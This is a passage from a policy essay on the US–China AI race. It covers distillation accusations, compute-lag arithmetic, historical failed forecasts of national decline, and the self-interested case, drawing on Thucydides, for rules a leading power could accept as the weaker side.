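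The technique gives the student model only some of the teacher's skills, and training the student still takes computing power. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that developers who relied on the technique too much would depend on other people's breakthroughs.

### The accusations of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies said these campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reported. The companies allegedly sent requests by several routes to get around access restrictions, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers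 to share, according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026).

Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict it when the purpose is to build a competing model. The clearest charge is therefore breach of contract. American officials have also suggested that some distillation amounts to intellectual property theft.

China replied the next day. A foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, credited the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". The commerce ministry defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. It promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, Chen and Li reported. Chinese officials had been milder in private. At a meeting in Chengdu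 in July, they told American officials that they were open to acting against real theft but made no firm commitment, according to AsiaOne.

The two Chinese replies do not fit together well, because if distillation is normal and Chinese companies practise it, self-reliance explains at most part of their progress. The papers and patents that Reuters found leave little doubt that distillation is widespread in China. They do not establish that the six companies broke their contracts on the scale alleged, and the Global Times complained that the advisory contained no evidence. The charge of a double standard has some force, but an American firm that trains on a Chinese open-weight model is using something its developer chose to publish, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models on the condition that customers do not distil them.

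The size of the American lead depends most on how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. If the official is right, Chinese progress should slow sharply once American companies get better at blocking distillation. Some evidence on this emerged in late 2026.

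### What slows them down

Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. It missed that date, partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to a person cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The new limits on rented chips could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases, but it reportedly expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign computing power.

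Distillation matters, but one late model is weak evidence that it matters most. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in the same month, and Moonshot is worried about chips. The Moonshot forecast comes from unnamed people and describes a complete loss of access. The American rule requires licences for large suppliers, so it may leave some access. Even so, doubling the interval would seriously set back a company only a few months behind.

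Chinese chips are scarce, and they run on software that Epoch AI describes as bug-prone and poorly documented, so Chinese developers prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. China also attracts less private investment in AI, with $12.4 billion in 2025 compared with $285.9 billion in the United States, according to ciw.news, although Chinese state funds make up part of the difference.

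### How long a follower needs

A simple calculation shows how a country with much less compute can stay close. Suppose that the leader has seven times the follower's compute, which is about the American ratio to China. Suppose also that methods improve so fast that each year developers need only a sixth of the compute to reach a given level of ability. After t years, the follower's fixed stock of compute does as much as 6^t times that stock does today. It matches today's leader when

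6^t = 7, so t = ln 7 / ln 6 ≈ 1.09 years.

The follower therefore needs about 13 months of progress in methods to make up a sevenfold advantage. This estimate depends a good deal on how fast methods improve. If they improved only threefold a year, the follower would need about 21 months.

The calculation rests on three assumptions, none of which is quite true: both sides have the same methods at the same time, both put the same share of their compute into their best model, and the follower's compute does not grow.

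| Change to the assumptions | Calculation | Years to match today's leader |
|---|---|---|
| None | ln 7 / ln 6 | 1.09 |
| New methods reach the follower six months late | 0.5 + ln 7 / ln 6 | 1.59 |
| Follower puts twice the leader's share into its best model | ln 3.5 / ln 6 | 0.70 |
| Follower puts half the leader's share into its best model | ln 14 / ln 6 | 1.47 |
| Follower's compute grows 2.5-fold a year | ln 7 / ln 15 | 0.72 |
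| Follower loses half its compute at the start | ln 14 / ln 6 | 1.47 |

Equal access to methods was a better assumption when laboratories published more. If American companies keep their best ideas secret, the follower must wait for leaks or work the ideas out for itself, and the whole delay is added to the time it needs to catch up. Distillation shortens that time by giving the follower some of the results of a method without the method itself.

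The concentration of compute could favour either side. Epoch AI finds that the leading laboratories do not use most of the world's AI compute. Much of the American total therefore does not contribute to the best American model, and a government that steered scarce chips to one or two developers could make up some of the difference. But the United States also has the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity, a ratio of about 14 to one, which implies a lag of a year and a half.

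The follower catches up much faster if its compute grows. The table's growth rate of 2.5-fold a year is Epoch AI's estimate for the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter. If China's compute grew at that rate, China would match today's leader in less than nine months, which is close to the seven or eight months that testers have measured. The agreement is partly luck, because nobody knows so exactly how fast methods improve. The last row roughly shows what American officials hope to achieve by ending the rental of chips abroad. Losing half its compute would delay the follower by less than five months, because it would keep the better methods.

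### Ahead all the time, with nothing kept for long

In this example, the follower eventually reaches the leader's current level, but by then the leader has moved ahead. If methods improve sixfold a year for both and neither side's compute grows, the leader keeps seven times as much compute and the lag stays at 13 months. The leader always has the best model, and the follower acquires each of its capabilities 13 months later.

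The head start that lets American companies repair their own systems first would therefore last about a year for each new capability. The Americans will have something better by then, but a rule that relied on China not having the earlier capability would be out of date.

China's lag in AI matters more to some customers than to others. A bank that must defend itself against the newest attacks needs the newest model, so its supplier has strong influence over it. A ministry that wants to translate documents needs only a model that is good enough, and once Chinese developers offer one, American developers cannot regain their influence by making a better translator. As Chinese models become good enough for more tasks, American influence over customers can decline even if the lag stays the same.

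To take the lead in models, China would have to increase its compute faster than America does, or its developers would have to find better methods and keep them to themselves. If China's annual growth factor for compute were 1.5 times America's, a seven-to-one American advantage would disappear in about five years (ln 7 / ln 1.5 ≈ 4.8). Epoch AI's forecasts for Huawei suggest the opposite trend until at least 2028, and AI that improves AI could change the calculation for either country. The lead in foreign adoption can shift much sooner, because a developer can switch models in an afternoon.

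## Why leaders misjudge their country's future standing

A government that makes rules assuming its country will stay ahead is relying on a forecast, even if nobody has written it down. Since 1945, politicians, economists and intelligence agencies have often predicted which country would be strongest and by when, and most of the predictions whose dates have passed were wrong.

### The Soviet Union and Japan

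In October 1961 the Soviet Communist Party adopted a programme that promised to overtake the United States in output per head by 1970 and to complete communism "in the main" by 1980. According to Fokin, Pivovarov and Brandenberger's *Building communism by numbers*, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, warned the drafters against promises "we will not be able to keep" but insisted on the 1970 target.

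In 1961, the CIA judged the industrial target in the Soviet party programme feasible on its face but expected the farm target to fail. Its *Economic Implications of Khrushchev's Speech on the Party Program* put Soviet industrial output at about 42 per cent of the American level. If Soviet industry grew by 9 to 10 per cent a year as planned, and American industry by 4.5 per cent, the two would be about equal by 1980.

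Soviet growth was already slowing. Industrial growth averaged 6.7 per cent a year from 1960 to 1963, according to Noren's *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*. At that rate, Soviet industry would have reached only 64 per cent of the American level by 1980. In 1966 Khrushchev's successors issued a five-year plan with lower targets, "quietly burying" Khrushchev's own, according to the newspaper report *New Five Year Plan* that year. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without overtaking the United States.

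Paul Samuelson's economics textbook, which millions of American students used, predicted in 1961 that Soviet output could pass American output between 1984 and 1997. By the 1980 edition, Samuelson had moved the dates to between 2002 and 2012 without acknowledging that the earlier forecast was failing, according to Marginal Revolution's *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks* (2010).

Japan was the next country expected to overtake the United States. In 1970 the futurist Herman Kahn predicted that its economy would do so around 2000, according to Bloomberg Opinion's *China Could Outrun the U.S. Next Year. Or Never* (2019). The journalist Eamonn Fingleton gave the same date in a 1995 book, and in 2000 he wrote that he was "more convinced than ever" of his analysis. At market exchange rates, Japan's economy was almost three quarters the size of America's in 1995, but about a seventh by 2024. Some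 Japanese experts were just as confident in the late 1980s, believing that American manufacturers could recover only by learning Japanese management, according to The Japan Times' *The crystal balls grow opaque* (2000).

### Krauthammer's unipolar moment

The American columnist Charles Krauthammer made a better forecast. In "The Unipolar Moment", published in *Foreign Affairs* at the end of 1990, he argued that the United States was now the only superpower and would have no equal for decades, though rivals would come, perhaps in another generation. Many people had expected the end of the Cold War to leave power spread among the United States, Europe and Japan. In 2002 he recalled his original estimate as thirty or forty years, provided Americans did not wreck their own economy.

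Krauthammer's forecast ran until sometime between 2020 and 2030. The United States had no equal for at least twenty years, and people still dispute whether China is one now. But by 2002 he thought his estimate was too modest and wrote of a unipolar era. He extended the forecast after a decade of American growth and a quick victory in Afghanistan, about a year after China joined the World Trade Organization.

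### The date when China's economy passes America's

Forecasts of when China's economy will overtake that of the United States show how much such predictions can change. The forecasts below compare the two economies at market exchange rates, except for the last, whose source does not specify the method.

| Year of forecast | Forecaster | When China would pass the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Standard Chartered | 2020 |
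| 2013 | Cebr | 2028 |
| 2014 | IHS | 2024 |
| 2020 | Cebr | 2028, brought forward from 2033 |
| 2021 | Cebr | 2030 |
| 2022 | Cebr | 2036 |
| 2022 | Goldman Sachs | around 2035 |
| 2026 | BRICS+ Thinking | by 2050 |

Bloomberg Opinion collected forecasts from Standard Chartered and IHS of when China's economy would overtake America's. Those dates have passed, and in 2024 China's economy was still less than two thirds the size of America's. The London consultancy Cebr first forecast 2028, according to *China Will Pass U.S. as No. 1 Economy in 2028* (McIntyre, 2013). By the time of the pandemic it had moved the date to 2033, but it then returned to 2028, partly because China's strict early lockdown had protected growth (World Economic Forum, *China to leapfrog U.S. as world's biggest economy by 2028*, 2021). Two years later it changed the date to 2036, partly because repeated lockdowns had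 stifled growth (The Times, *China's growth knocked off course by Covid lockdowns*, 2022).

Goldman Sachs' *The global economy in 2075* gives a date close to Cebr's latest. Anadolu Agency's *World's largest economies*, published in December 2026, includes the projection from BRICS+ Thinking. None of these forecasts has yet failed, but anyone who planned around the earlier ones would have planned for changes that did not happen when predicted.

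### Estimates of China's lag in AI

Experts tended to overestimate the American lead in AI. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said in April 2024 that Chinese companies were about two years behind. The following month Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, put the American lead at two to three years. By March 2025, two months after DeepSeek's reasoning model came out, the investor Kai-Fu Lee said the gap was about three months in some areas.

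Tsai and Schmidt overestimated the American lead, at least in models, since Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged by no more than 14 months in those years. Both may also have been thinking of chips and money, where the American lead was larger. Lee's estimate of three months was probably too low as a general figure, since the lag was still longer than that in 2026.

Anthropic made a bolder forecast in 2023, when it told potential investors that companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes this as an example of the belief that AI research done by AI will make a lead impossible to overcome. Chinese developers were still only months behind in late 2026, but the forecast is about later generations of models, so it has not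 failed yet.

### Extending a trend

The most common mistake in these cases was to assume that recent growth would continue. An economy that is behind can grow quickly by moving farm workers into factories and copying foreign methods, but it eventually runs out of workers to move and methods to copy. Noren reports that more than half of Soviet industrial growth from 1950 to 1963 came from adding labour and capital. The CIA concluded in 1964 that the Soviet Union could not keep adding them at that pace, and productivity growth had already fallen from nearly 5 per cent a year to about 2.

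Even a small change in growth moves the date a long way. If the leader's economy is R times the size of the follower's, and the two grow at annual rates a and b, the follower catches up after

t = ln R / ln((1 + b) / (1 + a)) years.

Bloomberg Opinion's figures for 2018 put the American economy at $20.54 trillion and the Chinese at $13.09 trillion, a ratio of 1.57. If China grew by 6 per cent a year and America by 2.2 per cent, China's economy would catch up in about 12 years, around 2030. But research published by the Brookings Institution suggested that official figures overstated China's economy by 16 per cent and its growth by about two percentage points. With those corrections, catching up would take about 34 years, until after 2050. Both estimates leave out inflation and exchange rates, which can move the date further still.

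The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Predicting Economic Booms in Japan and China* (2019) blames the same error for many of the failed forecasts about Japan. Levy and Peart's *Soviet growth and American textbooks* (2011) found that from 1960 to 1980 the textbooks described the Soviet economy as growing faster than America's while printing the same ratio between the two. The ratio would have changed if the Soviet economy had been growing faster, so the textbook authors should have noticed the error.

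### Counting the wrong resource

Forecasters also choose measures that have little to do with the power they are trying to predict. Soviet steel production far surpassed America's in the 1970s, and an earlier generation would have seen that as proof of victory. But Soviet factories used steel so wastefully that they still ran short of it, and Noren notes that the shortages held back the 1971–1975 plan.

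Economists do not agree even on whether China's economy has already passed that of the United States. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in China, it did so in 2013 according to Cebr (2023) and in 2017 according to Frankel's *Europe, the US, and China* (2026). Paul Krugman considers this the right measure of geopolitical weight. Frankel disagrees, arguing that if the two countries compete to put a naval base on a Pacific island, each can offer only what its currency will buy abroad. His argument is stronger for things a government buys from foreigners, such as bases or imported chips, and weaker for soldiers and engineers, whom China pays Chinese wages.

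The same problem arises with AI, where compute is a good guide to who can train the next model but a poor guide to whether foreign customers will need that model.

### How rivals respond

A country that falls behind usually tries to catch up. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Within a year Congress passed laws to create NASA and pay for more teaching of science, mathematics and languages. In the 1980s Japanese companies overtook American ones in sales of computer chips. The American government negotiated a trade agreement on chips with Japan in 1986, and a year later it started a joint research venture, Sematech, with 14 companies. American firms regained first place in 1993, though Korean competition and the success of Intel's processors probably helped them more than Sematech did.

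Chinese AI developers have responded to US chip controls by building more efficient models and buying chips from Huawei. Forecasters in either country therefore have to account for how their own country's policies affect the other's progress. They often leave these effects out because they are hard to estimate, so their forecasts assume that the other country will not respond.

### Secrecy and interest

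Rivals hide what they have, so estimates of their strength can be badly wrong for years. In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of the share of Soviet output going to defence from less than 8 per cent to between 11 and 13 per cent. About 90 per cent of the increase in the rouble estimates came from a better understanding of Soviet prices and costs. Soviet forces were no larger than the CIA had thought, but they were a heavier burden on the economy.

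The agency then made the opposite mistake. Soviet spending on new weapons levelled off around 1976, but the CIA kept reporting until 1983 that defence spending was growing by 4 to 5 per cent a year. Noren writes that senior people in the CIA and the Defense Department strongly resisted the lower figures because President Reagan's military build-up was gathering momentum. Soviet secrecy made spending hard to estimate, and some Americans also had reasons to prefer the larger number.

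Estimates of a rival's progress in AI often come from people who stand to gain from them. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash programme to build AI as capable as people in most fields, and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in Transformer, reports that one official later concluded the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". It also describes how companies invoked China to oppose a Californian safety bill in 2024. Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic, which wants tighter chip controls.

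Interests can bias estimates in different directions. A company that wants subsidies or fewer rules gains if the American lead looks narrow, while one that wants investors gains if its own lead looks impossible to close. Nvidia, which would like to sell more chips to China, benefits from the view that the export controls are failing. Officials should therefore ask what the source of an estimate stands to gain from it, although a motive does not make the estimate false. People with nothing to gain can also be wrong, as Samuelson was about Soviet growth for twenty years.

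### How well experts forecast

The best-known test of such judgements is in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). From the mid-1980s to 2003, he collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Most questions had three possible answers, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same, and the experts gave a probability for each. On average, they did about as well as someone who gives all three answers equal odds. Events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15 per cent of the time, and about a quarter of the events they called nearly certain did not happen.

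Specialists were hardly better at forecasting in their own fields than well-informed outsiders. Forecasters who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who combined several, especially over longer periods.

Tetlock's results also complicate the case against extending trends, because simple rules, such as predicting no change or a continuation of the recent rate of change, were more accurate than most of the experts. But most of his questions covered a few years, and a trend is much more likely to hold for two years than for thirty. In a later paper, he and three colleagues checked forecasts that ran for up to 25 years. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to borders. Some long-range questions are evidently easier than others, and nobody has tested enough forecasts about national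 standing to know whether it is easy or hard to predict.

Leaders who decide on war or trade may be more biased than analysts. In 2006 the political scientist Dominic Johnson and colleagues published an experiment in which about 200 volunteers played a computer war game. Each player led an imaginary country in a dispute over diamonds and could negotiate, fight or do nothing. Before playing, they predicted where they would finish among the 200. Players tended to be overconfident, especially those who went on to attack without provocation. Unbiased guesses would have averaged about 100th, but the attackers expected to finish around 60th and the rest around 75th.

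This is suggestive, but the volunteers had no advisers, had nothing important to lose, and were trying to win a short game rather than hold a lead for decades. *Fortune Favours the Bold* (2011), a later study by Johnson and two colleagues, offers a reason why overconfidence might survive among states. In its computer model of competing states, those that overrated themselves tended to crowd out those that judged their strength accurately. The bold states took many chances that cautious ones declined, and won often enough to grow. If the model resembles the real world at all, a country can profit for a long time from misjudging its strength, which gives its leaders little reason to correct the mistake.

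### Beijing and Washington

Around the start of 2021, Chinese officials began to repeat a phrase they attributed to Xi, "the East is rising and the West is declining". In a speech that January, Xi told senior officials that time and momentum were on China's side. China had contained Covid-19 while thousands of Americans were dying of it every day, and a mob had just stormed the US Capitol. That year China's economy reached about three quarters the size of America's, the highest proportion yet. By 2024 a property slump in China, strong American growth and a rising dollar had reduced that proportion to less than two thirds.

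Xi was thus extending a trend, and he took too little account of the American response. In October 2022 Washington restricted China's access to AI chips, part of the technological contest that Xi has called the "front line and main battlefield of international competition" (quoted in Williams 2025). He may still prove right over a longer period. China has since become much stronger in electric cars, batteries and AI models, which a comparison of total output in dollars largely misses. But once the leader has announced that the East is rising, it is hard for a Chinese official to report that it has stopped, so Beijing may be slow to notice if he is wrong.

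American leaders have easy access to contrary views, but they use two conflicting forecasts at once. They say China is about to catch up when they argue for fewer rules or more spending, yet they assume American technology will stay in demand for decades when they plan alliances and export programmes. Trump has said both that the United States leads "by a lot" and that guardrails might leave it far behind. Each claim suits the policy it is used to support, and neither includes a date by which it could be proved wrong.

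### The failed forecasts of American decline

A sceptic could read this record as good news for the United States, because the Soviet Union and Japan did not overtake it and the predicted date for China to do so keeps getting later. In 1988 the political scientist Samuel Huntington counted five waves of predictions of American decline since the 1950s, beginning with Sputnik. Fogel (2005) notes that at the end of the Second World War many economists feared long stagnation in America, just before a great boom. Huntington thought the warnings were useful because they prompted Americans to fix what was wrong. If he was right, some of the forecasts failed because people believed them and acted on them.

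Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth of Dartmouth College make the most careful case that American primacy continues. In "The Myth of Multipolarity", published in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023, they accept that the American lead is smaller than in the 1990s but argue that no other country comes close to matching the United States in every kind of power. China's armed forces are formidable near its coast but cannot operate across the world as American forces do. In high technology, American companies earned 53 per cent of global profits and Chinese companies 6 per cent. Building such strength takes decades, so they do not expect China to catch up soon.

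American leaders who expect their country to remain the strongest overall are probably right. The American economy has been the world's largest at market exchange rates since the late nineteenth century, and no forecast of its replacement has yet come true. Leads in particular technologies have been far less secure. The United States was the main producer of rare earths until the 1980s and now depends on China for them. It lost its monopoly of the atomic bomb in four years. It lost first place in chips to Japan and then won it back. A country can remain the strongest in the world and still come to depend on others in one important field, where it would want the protection of rules.

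In AI, the argument of Brooks and Wohlforth therefore applies much better to chips, which require slowly accumulated factories and skill, than to models.

### What "temporary" leaves out

People who want the United States to accept limits on its power often point out that dominance is temporary. This has been true of every great power so far, but an official needs a time scale to make much use of it. If the chance of losing a lead is a constant h each year, the chance of losing it within T years is 1 − (1 − h)^T.

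| Chance of losing the lead each year | Within 3 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 18% |
| 5% | 14% | 64% |
| 20% | 49% | 99% |

Nobody knows how likely the leading country in AI is to lose its lead in any given year, and past forecasts give reason to distrust anyone who claims to know. But a government usually has some idea of how long a rule will last. Washington has rewritten its chip controls several times since 2022, so an official drafting the next version can reasonably ignore a risk of 1 or even 5 per cent a year. A treaty or a founding agreement might last for twenty years or more, and over that period even a 5 per cent annual risk makes losing the lead more likely than not.

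The United States could also lose its lead without becoming dependent on China. American and Chinese models could become equally good, and customers would then use the competition between suppliers to get better terms. For the United States to need protection from a Chinese cut-off, Chinese models would have to be better or cheaper, American users would have to depend on them, and Beijing would have to be willing to withhold them. Each condition makes this outcome less likely than China simply overtaking the United States in a ranking.

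### A plan for finishing second

It is possible to prepare for that outcome without predicting it. Sebastian Elbaum and Adam Segal proposed this in "What If China Wins the AI Race?", a *Foreign Affairs* article that Semafor's *US should prepare for possibility of losing AI race to China* (2025) brought to wider notice that June. They wanted Washington to go on competing but to take several precautions:

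- American standards officials would develop tests that cover a model's cost, transparency and ease of modification as well as its ability, so that American models could attract buyers even if they were no longer the most capable.
- The government would promote common interfaces through the International Organization for Standardization, so that customers could change models cheaply.
- Developers would put a layer of software between their applications and the model underneath, which they could then replace without rebuilding everything.
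- In fields such as medical diagnosis, fraud detection and traffic control, companies using a strong foreign model would check its answers against those of a weaker but trusted one.
- Washington would allow some sharing of American data with foreign developers, with protection for privacy, where the benefits were large enough. If a Chinese tool diagnosed illness much more accurately, for example, American hospitals should be able to use it.

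Most of these measures would be useful whichever country led. A hospital that can change models in a week is also safer if an American supplier goes bankrupt. The checking system is the most doubtful measure. A weaker model can catch a stronger one's arithmetic mistakes or dangerous doses, but it may also reject a correct diagnosis that is too complex for it to assess. Elbaum and Segal acknowledge that such checks would cost money and slow answers.

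Easier switching also has a disadvantage for the country that is ahead. If it adopted common interfaces, Washington would give up some of its hold on foreign customers now so that Americans could leave a Chinese supplier later. This trade-off may be why the White House's plan, published a month after the article, adopted so little of it.

The article's proposals would help less against a deliberate cut-off. If Beijing withheld a model that was clearly better than anything else, American companies could switch smoothly, but only to a worse model. Downloaded copies of open-weight models would only reduce the loss. Precautions at home can limit the damage from a cut-off, but obliging the supplier to keep selling would require an agreement that China had already accepted.

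## The argument for rules a country could accept as the weaker side

In 416 BC the Athenians landed about 3,400 soldiers on Melos, a small island in the Aegean, and demanded that it join their empire. Melos was a colony of Sparta, Athens's enemy in the Peloponnesian War, but had stayed neutral until the Athenians plundered its land. Before attacking, the generals sent envoys to talk to the island's leaders. Thucydides presents the talks as a conversation in *The Peloponnesian War*, in a passage scholars call the Melian Dialogue. It contains an early version of the argument that a strong state should keep rules it may need later.

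The Athenian envoys refused to discuss justice, which they thought mattered only between equals, while "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". So the Melians appealed to Athenian interests. They said that people in danger should be able to ask for fair treatment, and that the Athenians should preserve this common protection because they might need it too. They warned that if Athens fell, it would face "the heaviest vengeance". The envoys answered, "The end of our empire, if end it should, does not frighten us". They thought a rival empire like Sparta would treat a defeated Athens less harshly than its own subjects would if they overthrew it. They accepted the risk and offered to let the Melians keep their land if they paid tribute.

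The Melians refused, and surrendered the following winter after a siege. The Athenians killed all the grown men they captured, sold the women and children into slavery and sent 500 colonists to live on the island. The classicist Bosworth writes that for most readers the dialogue is "the paradigm of imperial brutality".

Eleven years later the Spartan commander Lysander captured almost the whole Athenian fleet. Xenophon writes in *Hellenica* that nobody in Athens slept on the night the news arrived, and that people mourned less for the dead than for themselves, because they expected to suffer what they had done to the Melians and several other small communities. Nearly all of Athens's remaining allies deserted it. Lysander blockaded the harbour, many Athenians starved, and the city surrendered in 404 BC.

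Corinth and Thebes wanted to destroy Athens. The Spartans refused, saying they would not enslave a Greek city that had done great service against the Persians about 75 years earlier. But they made the Athenians pull down their long walls, give up all but twelve ships and follow Sparta in war. Lysander had already taken the surviving Melians home.

So the envoys had judged Sparta fairly well, and the Athenians who lay awake in 405 were too pessimistic. Sparta's mercy did not depend on any rule that Athens had kept, and many historians suspect that Sparta also wanted Athens as a counterweight to Thebes. But for months the Athenians' lives depended on what their enemies decided, and after Melos they could hardly appeal to a principle that victors should spare the defeated. The Melians' warning may owe something to hindsight. Thucydides was in exile during the talks, lived to see Athens lose,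 and admitted that he made speakers say what he thought the occasion demanded.

### The four premises

Modern versions of the argument also appeal to self-interest. In May 2003, two months after the invasion of Iraq, *Bill Clinton's Remarks at the Asia Society Annual Dinner 2003* described the United States as having the strongest economy and the most political influence "at least for the time being". Clinton admitted that with every agreement you "give up some of your freedom of action". But he thought the alternative was for a country to do as it pleased in an increasingly lonely world, where others would eventually catch up in one area or another.

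Kishore Mahbubani, a former Singaporean diplomat, asked in a 2015 lecture at Harvard whether Americans would feel comfortable if China behaved as the United States does when it is the only superpower, The Harvard Crimson reported. In *The Rise of Global Civilization*, published in The National Interest, he urged American policymakers to watch for every loophole they were creating in international law, because a later power could use it too.

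The argument has four premises:

1. The state may be the weaker side at some time while the rule still applies.
2. The rule would then protect it against something that matters.
3. The stronger rival would keep the rule or pay a real price for breaking it.
4. Accepting the rule now would not itself cause the state to lose its lead.

Anyone who thinks that strong states have a moral duty to treat others fairly can support such rules without these premises, which are meant to persuade a government that considers only its own country's interests. The premises may be true of some rules but not others, so the argument cannot justify restraint in general. The Athenian envoys had an answer to each premise, and modern objections are often similar.

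### Whether the state may be weaker while the rule applies

The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan explain in *The Reason of Rules* (1985) why selfish people might agree on fair rules. Someone voting on a single tax bill knows whether it will cost them money, but someone choosing the procedure parliament will use to pass all tax bills for the next thirty years does not know whether they will be rich or poor, or in the majority or the minority, when most of those bills come up. They therefore have a selfish reason to choose a procedure they could tolerate in any of those positions. Brennan and Buchanan call this condition the veil of uncertainty. The uncertainty is greater for rules that are more general and last longer.

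The phrase "veil of uncertainty" resembles the "veil of ignorance" in the philosopher John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), but the ideas differ. Rawls imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing their own class, talents or beliefs, or even the odds of ending up in any particular position. He argued that they would take special care of the worst off. Because the exercise is meant to find out what is just, a millionaire's objection that he is in fact rich is irrelevant. Under the veil of uncertainty, the millionaire knows that he is rich and may reasonably ask how likely he is to stay rich. If he almost certainly will, he has little selfish reason to choose a rule that protects the poor.

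The American government knows that it is ahead in AI, so it can be almost certain of being the stronger side under a rule that will last a year. It can be much less certain over twenty years, and less certain about models than about chips, where the American lead is larger and harder to copy.

The best objection to the premise is that the United States may never become the weaker side. AI might make its lead permanent, or China might fail to catch up, as the Soviet Union and Japan did. As they left Melos, the Athenian envoys made the related complaint that the islanders treated the future as more certain than what was in front of them. The complaint was fair, since the islanders were counting on a Spartan rescue that never came.

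One reply is that the premise requires only a reasonable chance of reversal. Leaders have such a poor record of judging how long their lead will last that they should distrust any estimate that puts this chance close to zero. That is a good reason to take the risk seriously, but it does not show that the risk is large. Whether a country should accept a rule that requires major sacrifices now depends on how large the risk is.

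Many Chinese leaders expect their country to rise, so they too may think they already know its future position. If Washington expects to stay ahead and Beijing expects to overtake it, both will prefer to leave the stronger country unconstrained. They would agree on a rule most easily if each privately suspected that the other's forecast might be right.

### Whether the rule would protect it

A declining leader may need protection from something the rule does not cover. The Athenian envoys worried more about rebellious subjects than about Sparta, and no understanding with Sparta would have helped them against a revolt. Similarly, a ban on cutting off foreign users would not help an American hospital much if Beijing left the hospital's Chinese model running but withheld the next three versions. AI also changes so fast that a treaty written around today's models might end up covering only models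 that nobody uses any more.

The drafters can reduce this problem by asking what American users would need if the best models were Chinese, and writing that into the rule. A hospital would probably want notice, a stated reason and continued access to the version it already uses. In June 2026 the American government gave Anthropic's customers none of these. If American officials would object to Beijing sending a letter like the one they sent to Anthropic, the rule should forbid such letters.

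It also helps to assign duties to any state in a given position rather than to named countries. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty counts only states that tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear powers, so no state can move from one category to the other. A rule for "any state whose companies supply advanced models abroad" would bind the United States today and China if their positions reversed.

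Exceptions need the same care, as Mahbubani's warning about loopholes suggests. If American negotiators insist that each government may judge for itself what its national security requires, China will later have the same right, which it has already claimed for rare earths. A rule with that exception would give a weaker United States little protection, whatever its other terms.

### Whether the stronger rival would keep it

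The Athenian envoys said that anyone "having the same power as we have" would behave as they did. The most serious objection to the argument is that this may be true of China. The United States would then accept a rule's limits while it was strong and gain nothing from them when it was weak, because a country that has just taken the lead has little need of the old leader's goodwill and can demand new terms.

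Domestic politics provides some evidence that powerful groups accept limits because they expect to lose power. Tom Ginsburg's *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003) compares new constitutional courts in Asia. In South Korea in 1987, several rival leaders each had a real chance of winning or losing the presidency, and they created a court that became strong. In Taiwan, where one party had long dominated and expected to continue, the court was much weaker for most of that party's rule. Under what Ginsburg calls the insurance theory, a party that may soon be in opposition wants judges who can stop the next government from abusing it, even though the same judges can also stop the party while it governs.

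In "When the Devil Turns…" (2003), the legal scholar Matthew Stephenson examined why later governments obey a court that an earlier one created. He modeled two parties that take turns in office. Each obeys the court while it governs so that the other will do the same. The arrangement lasts if elections are competitive enough, the parties care enough about the future, and the court's rulings are moderate enough that neither party is better off defying it. Stephenson also found, in data from many countries, that independent courts were more common where political competition was stronger.

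The comparison is useful, but the conditions Stephenson identified are less likely to hold between Washington and Beijing. A governing party faces an election every few years and knows it will probably lose again. China might overtake the United States once and then stay ahead, or at least expect to, and its leaders would then have no reason to obey the rules as insurance against falling behind. They could break a rule out of the same overconfidence that makes American leaders reluctant to accept it. A party that fears losing can also try to rig the next election instead of strengthening the courts, and a state that fears losing its lead may similarly take preventive action against its rival.

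China would have other reasons to comply, especially if its lead were incomplete. If the best models were Chinese but the best chips still came from Taiwan and its American customers, Washington could restrict chip sales to China in response to Beijing cutting off American users. It could do so without a rule, but a rule would help to establish who had started the dispute and make it easier for allies to join the retaliation. A Chinese company that broke a promise to American customers would also lose customers in Brazil and Indonesia, if they had alternatives.

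Mahbubani hopes for more than grudging compliance. In the text of the 2015 lecture published by CIRSD, a research centre, he expects China to take many of its cues from how the United States behaves now. China did copy American restrictions in its rare-earth rules of October 2025, but it is less clear that it would copy American restraint. A more encouraging precedent is that China abolished its rare-earth quotas after losing a case at the World Trade Organization, though by then it had been a member for more than a decade and valued its membership.

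This reply therefore only partly answers the objection. China would probably keep some rules, particularly those it could not break without everyone noticing and many resenting it, and the United States should expect to make concessions in return for a promise that may fail. The argument can still hold, since insurance can be worth buying even if the insurer might not pay.

### Ikenberry on self-binding

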